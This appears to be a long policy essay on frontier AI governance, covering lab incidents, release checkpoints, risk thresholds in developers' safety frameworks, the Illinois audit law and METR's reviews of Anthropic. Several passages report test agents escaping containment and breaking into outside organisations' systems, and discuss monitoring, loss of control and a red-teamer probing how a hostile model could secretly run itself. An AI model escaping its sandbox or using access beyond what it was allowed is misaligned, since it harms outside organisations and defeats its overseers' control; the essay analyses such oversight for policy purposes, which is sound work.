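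The harm was small, but OpenAI was slow to find and report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

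This agent, too, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A release assessment mostly tests whether the version customers will use is safe, so it reveals little about an agent like this one. The evidence from those 54 days suggests that nobody would have noticed quickly if the agent had broken into something. Before internal use, assessors could have considered who would notice a break-in, and whether an agent without filters should be on the open internet at all.

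### Does European law reach a test?

Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg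 report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. On the broadest reading of this exemption, a company whose test accidentally shut down a hospital's computers would not have broken the AI Act, though it might have broken other laws. Bloomberg's sources argued, however, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

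Pistillo suggests another way around the exemption, which ends when a company puts an AI system into service. Putting a system into service could include giving it to the company's own staff. The Act would then cover an agent that employees use for their work, but not an experiment on an unfinished model. For a general-purpose model, the argument needs an extra step, such as treating the model as part of a system that staff use. Pistillo considers the question open.

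The exemption fits OpenAI's prototype best and GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because partners outside the company already had Sol, though perhaps not in Europe. There is a good reason to exempt tests, since a company shouldn't need permission to look for dangers in its own model. But a legislature could leave companies free to choose their tests and still require them, even before release, to contain the models they are testing and report any escape.

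### Dangerous knowledge from unreleased models

A model can also create a danger without escaping containment. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards meant to replace older cryptography. They told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

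The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, unlike the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Its researchers had found those attacks with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe.

Withholding the models from the public would not contain this kind of knowledge, because a thief would need only the researchers' notes, not the weights. So the companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to their internal models as well as the commercial ones.

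The cryptography findings are also the best argument for testing early. The weaknesses had always been there, and another laboratory or a foreign government could have found them first. If the companies had waited until the last week before launch to test cryptography, everyone who has to replace the old methods would have had less warning.

### Is release too early to know the risk?

Testers missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5, despite long testing before its launch. Even if the bypass added little danger, as Anthropic says, it shows that outsiders can quickly find what testers missed.

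A model's prompts, the databases it works with and the tools outsiders build around it strongly influence what it can do, as Stix and colleagues point out, and all of these can change after release. The danger also depends on events outside the model, such as whether defenders have installed security patches.

All of this supports assessing a model again after release, but it is a poor reason to skip the assessment before release, because the people who discover a danger through use may be the ones it harms.

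Staged release is a compromise: a developer first gives a model, or its riskiest abilities, to a few users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold. The developer learns from real use while it can still withdraw access from a few known customers. However, trusted testers don't behave like criminals, so they may show how well the model finds flaws in a bank's software without revealing how a gang would get around the model's filters.

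### Comparing the checkpoints

A developer can stop and assess a model at several points. Waiting generally lets the developer learn more, but it also increases the number of people who could already have been harmed.

| Checkpoint | What the developer knows | What it can still reverse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The planned computing power and data, and how the previous model did | Everything | Cheap to do, but a wrong forecast can delay a harmless model |
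| Before internal use | Early test results, often on an unfinished version | Staff access, but not a theft or an escape | Slower research, repeated for many versions |
| Staged release | Fuller test results, then reports from selected users | Access for a few known users | Other customers wait, and the developer or officials choose who goes first |
| Public release on the developer's servers | Test results and any lessons from the earlier stage | Access, but not harm already done | Delay for all customers |
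| After a major update | How people have used and attacked the model | The update, by going back to the old version | Repeated testing, and disputes over which updates count |

The check at the start of training can't replace the later ones, because a model can develop skills that weren't in its training plan, as Mythos Preview did with writing exploits. The start of training is still the right time to decide how to protect the weights, since they can be stolen as soon as training ends. A developer can reduce the risk of theft after training by encrypting the model, as OpenAI did with its prototype, or by deleting the weights. METR therefore goes a little too far when it considers training much harder to reverse than internal use or a release on the developer's servers because stopping the training doesn't remove the risk of theft. However, the developer can't recover a copy that a thief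 already has.

The check before internal use looks the most neglected and is also the hardest to organise. METR placed a red-teamer inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out how a hostile Claude might secretly set itself running there, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A developer could do this for a major model but not for every version that its staff try. METR recommends, at a minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before internal use becomes widespread, which would leave a small team free to work with early versions. Stix and colleagues would go further and have companies write a system card before internal use, share it with selected officials and limit which staff can use the model.

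Internal checks also slow down useful work, including safety research, and a developer already has its own reasons to keep its agents from getting out of control. Those reasons did not prevent any of the summer's incidents. Containment and live monitoring would be the cheapest improvements, and a company can set them up once and use them for every model. They would also have done more than another round of capability tests to prevent the breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare.

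The developer of a closed model can accept some uncertainty at public release because it can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model. A short staged release followed by continued monitoring is therefore reasonable. An update needs a full assessment only if quick tests show a clear change in ability, or if the developer has removed a safeguard or given the model new tools.

### Why open weights need the strictest check

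Publishing a model's weights removes later opportunities to assess and restrict the model, so the assessment before publication has to cover everything that later assessments would have covered.

The earlier example can show roughly how much stricter testing should be for open models than for closed ones. In that example, 10% of new models were dangerous, tests caught 70% of them, and 3.6% of the models that passed were dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous model does its harm evenly over a year, and that the developer of a closed model notices after one month and withdraws it. This prevents eleven-twelfths of the harm, which is equivalent to cutting the 3.6% to 0.3%. The developer of an open model can't withdraw it, so for equal safety, testing alone would have to reduce the figure to 0.3%. With the same rate of false alarms, the tests would have to catch almost 98% of dangerous models instead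 of 70%.

These numbers are invented, and the difference shrinks if equally capable open models are already available. The strictest check therefore matters most for the first open model with a new capability.

A risk assessment before a model's weights are published should test the model as an attacker would use it, retrained and without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. It should also leave a safety margin for future tools that could make the model more capable, because people will still be able to run it years later.

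An open developer can also stage its release by offering the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. With a few months, a developer would learn much more about how people use and abuse its model, and software maintainers would have time to fix the flaws the model finds. But people who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait, and a competitor might publish a similar model in the meantime.

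## Who sets the thresholds

If a law requires developers to assess their models, someone must still decide which models it covers and how much risk is acceptable. Legislators have mostly decided which models are covered, using training computation and revenue. They have left most of the decision about acceptable risk to developers, whose frameworks describe unacceptable capabilities in words such as "significant" and "severe".

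### Which models the rules cover

The EU's rules for models with systemic risk apply above 10²⁵ operations of training computation. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations, along with a revenue threshold of $500 million. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum) and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost $140 million. A well-funded start-up could cross the European threshold, but few companies can spend $140 million on training one model.

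The European threshold is also more flexible than California's. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California wrote its figure into the statute, so only the legislature can change it.

Computation is easy to count, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger. The most common problem is that algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threefold yearly improvement as an illustration. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations would drop below the American threshold almost immediately. About two years later it would take only 10²⁵ operations and drop below the European threshold too.

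Distillation causes a similar problem. A small model trained on a large one's outputs can stay below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it. A law could add the large model's computation to the total, but a developer that had copied a competitor's model wouldn't know the figure. Narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences, may need too little computation to reach the threshold, and the European and Californian rules cover only general-purpose models anyway.

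A fixed threshold eventually covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. OpenAI could have done 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours with the chips Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025, at the speed assumed above. Models well behind the frontier will soon pass that threshold.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold exempts small firms. But revenue measures sales, so California's heavier duties didn't apply to Z.ai when it released GLM-5.2. They also wouldn't apply to a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing.

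These faults matter less if developers only have to run some quick tests when a model crosses the threshold. Including a harmless model then creates little extra work, so legislators can set the threshold low and let a regulator add dangerous models that fall below it. The US government's classified benchmark measures hacking ability directly, but officials can use it only once they have the model and a reason to test it.

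### Three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two main thresholds for these weapons. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline for comparison |
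|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Lets a well-funded team develop a novel weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold) |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Tools available in 2021 (lower threshold) |
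| Google DeepMind | Lets attackers with low to medium resources pose a material risk of "significant" harm | Lets the same attackers pose a material risk of "severe" harm | A world without generative AI (in the 2025 version) |

OpenAI's two thresholds match the "High" and "Critical" levels in its older Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes. Google DeepMind's two thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither focuses on an expert team designing a new agent, as the other two companies' higher thresholds mainly do.

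None of the companies states how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Even an exact estimate of uplift from the laboratory trial with 153 novices would therefore not show whether the models had crossed any of these thresholds. Two companies could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

Google DeepMind's distinction between significant and severe harm is the least clear. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, a British research centre, points out that the company doesn't explain how the two differ in practice. OpenAI does define severity. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, figures that closely follow Californian law. But it doesn't state how likely such an event has to be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

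### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic changed its policy the most. In May 2025 it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its stronger security standard covered. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but relaxing the standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

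In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new weapons thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

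OpenAI kept its April 2025 thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a two-week pause in part of the company's training, prompted by early evidence about Astra and by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework.

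Google DeepMind added its lower, "tracked" threshold in April 2026 to manage some risks before they became severe. It also raised the security it recommends, including protection against insiders, for models that cross a critical misuse threshold. The GovAI researcher welcomes both changes but notes that the framework doesn't identify who can block a release.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team works at SaferAI, the non-profit that later evaluated GLM-5.2. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion.

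Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have raised its score considerably by copying its competitors' practices.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
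| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Copying one another would help companies most with governance. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so none had a good model to copy.

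The scores measure whether a company has published a commitment, so a company could score well while breaking its promises and would score badly if it did careful work without describing it. The criteria also come from earlier work led by one of the scorers, so people who disagree with that approach to risk management will give the percentages less weight. All the scores predate the 2026 changes, but anyone can easily confirm the lack of a stated risk tolerance by reading the current frameworks.

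### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of thirteen companies explicitly or implicitly judged their models' risks relative to competitors' models. OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

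This is partly reasonable, because if a criminal can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's filters may mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. GovAI objects that no aviation regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison isn't quite fair, since OpenAI's filters become less useful when attackers can switch to an unprotected model, while an airline's precautions work just as well after another airline's crashes.

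But attackers don't always switch to the weaker model. They may not know about it, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage by combining the two models. The argument barely applies to loss of control. GovAI observes that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing a second with the same risk could double the total.

The clauses could also lower standards across the industry step by step. For example, if five companies' filters each block 99% of dangerous requests and one company cuts its filters to 90% to please customers, a clause like OpenAI's might let the others fall to 91%. If the first company then cuts to 80%, the others could follow to 81%, and nothing in the clause would require them to go back up. Having few competitors makes this worse, because each has a large share of the market and its cuts give the others a commercial reason to follow. If there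 were hundreds of small developers, one careless company would have few customers and the rest could ignore it.

Open-weight models could start the same process, because they trail closed models by only months and users can remove their safeguards. A company could therefore argue that, for almost any capability, a comparable model without safeguards will exist within a year. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a general retreat, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

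Google DeepMind's April framework still counts the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic has replaced its clause with narrower promises for models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make that case for their own models, it will at least match their safeguards. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which a competitor is a few months behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

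### How a numerical risk threshold would work

A limit on risk measured against a fixed baseline would not loosen when a competitor became careless. Koessler and colleagues would use such a limit mainly to choose capability thresholds.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Twenty groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model. If the model raises each group's chance to q, the yearly risk grows by about

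20 × (q − 0.0001).

For the increase to stay within 0.001, q can be at most 0.00015, which is 1.5 times the original chance. The developer's capability threshold would therefore be an uplift of 1.5 times. If only two groups a year made an attempt, the same limit would allow an uplift of six times.

A developer can measure uplift, though even the laboratory trial was too imprecise to show whether the models' uplift was above or below 1.5 times. The number of groups is much harder for a company to estimate, although an intelligence agency might have some idea.

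Aviation regulators face a similar difficulty but have better ways to handle it. The American limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would suffer a given type of failure about once in 20 years. Test flights can't confirm such a low rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often individual parts fail and how many would have to fail together. AI models have no parts with known failure rates, and attackers adapt to precautions.

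A numerical limit for AI would therefore be much less reliable than the one for aircraft, but it would still make the disagreement clearer. In the example, a critic could accept the limit of 0.1 percentage points and dispute the number of groups, or accept the estimate and argue that the limit is too high. With a word like "significant", nobody can tell whether people disagree about the estimate or the limit.

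### Who should decide

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and twice in that time clarified when AI would count as having dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that AI would have to double the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July the company added that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It gave sensible reasons, but both times it chose the reading that is harder to meet, and no regulator had to agree.

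The company that sets the threshold has a conflict of interest, because it loses money if its model crosses it. Developers do sometimes act against that interest, as OpenAI did when it designated Astra as Critical. The designation brought stricter and more expensive safeguards, and the company says the resulting security work was very costly and caused great delay. But outsiders can't easily tell how secure the people who make these judgements are in their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

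The people at risk have not given developers the authority to decide how much danger they should face. Anthropic seems to accept this. In its policy, it concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), can combine the knowledge of many companies and outside experts. They are well suited to technical questions, such as which baseline to use or how large an uplift trial must be, but less suited to deciding how many deaths are tolerable, which is a political question. Developing an ISO standard also usually takes about three years, during which open-weight models could catch up with several generations of closed ones. Because so few companies build frontier models, those companies would probably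 supply many of the experts.

A regulator can compare evidence from several developers and, if the law allows, use classified information about attackers. It can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set risk thresholds. But regulators have their own conflicts of interest, since they may depend on the developers for expertise and access, or come under pressure from a government that wants its national companies to win.

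European regulators already have some say in setting thresholds. The EU's code, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Because the companies write the tiers, a company could comply by adding a tier far beyond anything its model can do. The European Commission could prevent this by publishing its own minimum tiers.

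Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide what risks the public should bear, and the British committee of MPs wants the government to define acceptable risk. But legislators know less about the models and act slowly, and companies lobby them. They do best with choices that won't go out of date in a year, such as California's definition of a catastrophe. The number of deaths that counts as catastrophic doesn't change when algorithms improve.

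Aviation regulation is one model for dividing the work. Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over aircraft safety without choosing a failure rate. The FAA's rules required catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and its guidance defined that phrase as a probability of one in a billion. For AI, a legislature could define the harm and authorize a regulator to set and update capability thresholds. Standards bodies could specify the tests, and developers could adopt stricter thresholds.

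The legislature should also decide who bears the burden of proof, which it can do without estimating probabilities. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. A law could require this caution. That requirement would affect many release decisions, because test results near a threshold are often unclear.

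## Who audits the developers

A threshold does little good unless someone trustworthy checks whether a model has crossed it, and at the moment the developer usually does the checking. Most proposals for outside checks use the word "audit", but the word covers several kinds of check, and a company can do well on one while failing another.

A developer might promise to withhold any model that doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task. An outside tester would measure how much the model helps novices. A compliance auditor would check that the company ran the trial it promised and acted on the result. Neither would assess whether doubling is a sensible limit, which requires a judgement about the framework itself. If the company had promised to withhold only models that make novices ten times as successful, it could pass a compliance audit every year while releasing very dangerous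 models.

METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 remotely on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's June release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, and based this partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. These findings are useful evidence about Mythos 5, but they don't show whether Anthropic follows its own policy.

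*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. Developers keep many models at once, including prototypes and versions with fewer safeguards. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as customers use it would have missed the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An audit of a developer's online service could also miss that the model weights are poorly protected.

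### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor has access to more information and relies less on claims it cannot verify.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of a model and some internal information | Most of what the company states | Already |
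| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, sample logs, staff interviews and a partial view of how the model works inside | That the areas sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
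| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that customers get the model that was tested, and read the records of how the company decided to release it. That should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could probably still deceive the auditor if it set out to. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, for example by accounting for the company's computing power so that it can't hide a large training run. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company,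 such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The proposal recommends that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading ones soon move up to AAL-2. The leading developers could be defined, for example, as those whose models came within three months of the state of the art in the past year. Moonshot would have qualified in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general capability. But the scheme is designed for closed models, and only parts of it apply to open weights.

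Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 million on cloud computing every half hour in 2025, so money is not the main obstacle for the largest developers. Staff time and the risk of leaks probably matter more.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. The proposal would have auditors review a company's governance once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for daily changes. This would suit assessment before release quite well, because an auditor who already knew the company's tests and staff could check a new model much faster than one starting from nothing.

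### What Illinois will require

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, since earlier laws rely on what developers report about themselves.

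The audit requirement uses the same thresholds for training computation and revenue as California's heavier duties. Each company that meets them must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

Lawyers differ in how they describe the scope of the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower account is right, the auditor may not have to check whether a company reported its incidents. Either way, the auditor must assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, and recommend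 improvements.

This is a compliance audit. The auditor must explain each way a company departed from the requirements, but the summaries mention no duty to test models or judge whether the company's thresholds are too high. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get a clean report. The audit is also annual and doesn't delay releases, so a company could launch several models between reports.

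The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, no financial interest in the developer. The law also entitles the auditor to all necessary materials, subject to the company's security rules, whereas METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary.

Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see it.

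The law's worst flaw is that the attorney general sees only a redacted version of the company's report. There are good reasons to hide details of a security weakness from the public, but few of them apply to an attorney general who has to decide whether the company broke the law. A court could presumably order the company to produce the full report in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need enough evidence to sue, and the redactions may have removed that evidence.

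Latham & Watkins finds nothing like the Illinois audit in California's or New York's law, and Levi and colleagues agree. Some accounts say that New York does require audits, perhaps because earlier drafts of the RAISE Act did. New York will instead have an oversight office that can evaluate large developers directly. The office could examine whatever concerns it, while the Illinois audit has a fixed scope but is more certain to happen every year.

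### Can anyone audit without standards?

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objects that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because there are no national standards to apply. The objection has some force. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and judge whether a company has "substantially" complied, but *Frontier AI Auditing*, which strongly favours audits, concedes that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI.

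Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, makes a more fundamental criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nor is there a settled method, like checking a bank balance in a financial audit, for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

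Cotra's argument is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to checking whether a company did what it promised. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, is mostly about whether certain ratings appear in certain documents. Without a national standard, an auditor could also check whether a safety test took place before a release, who approved the release and whether anyone overruled the safety team.

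TechNet is right about the vaguer words in companies' thresholds, such as "significant". But the developers chose those words, and an auditor would help the public by reporting that a threshold was too vague to check. The start date leaves more than a year to write better criteria. An early standard, AEF-1, already covers evaluators' independence and their freedom to choose methods. If Illinois waited for a complete national standard, auditors would have little experience to draw on when writing one.

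### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are the best public example of an outsider judging a company's safety argument. METR reviewed different parts in October and November, with very different access each time.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

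METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

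METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it based this on the model's limited ability, which provides less protection with every new model. Good safeguards might also have protected against the next model. A reader who learned only that METR had agreed would therefore be too reassured. METR also could not independently confirm that Anthropic had run its tests as described, because it saw only the company's own account of them.

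A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, describes six METR staff with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and says that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. This looks close to AAL-2, only a few months later than *Frontier AI Auditing* had suggested was possible.

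METR next used extensive access to non-public data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly over a small numerical difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"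 would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it concealed from anyone without the private version how close Anthropic was to the point at which, by its own definition, AI dramatically accelerates research.

The public still can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose both that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are better than those in Illinois, where the developer itself explains the redactions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence has several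 plausible interpretations, so a second auditor might have read it differently.

Outside reviews have also changed what companies do. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set of test transcripts that its own search for incidents had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these transcripts led the company to a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

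Four of the five developers with the most computing power (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could go rogue. The fifth, SpaceXAI, was not among the participants.

### Is METR independent?

The most hostile account of these arrangements is the blogger SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which concludes that METR is not. Gyges objects in particular to the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND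 Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and several of its conclusions were awkward for Anthropic. But independence rules for accountants forbid certain relationships even without proof of bias, because bias is hard to prove and the public has to be able to trust the result. By that standard, METR's disclosures are honest but don't solve the problem.

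Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Auditors work from samples and are always outnumbered, so the comparison isn't very informative. It is more worrying that such a small organisation reviews several of the largest developers at once.

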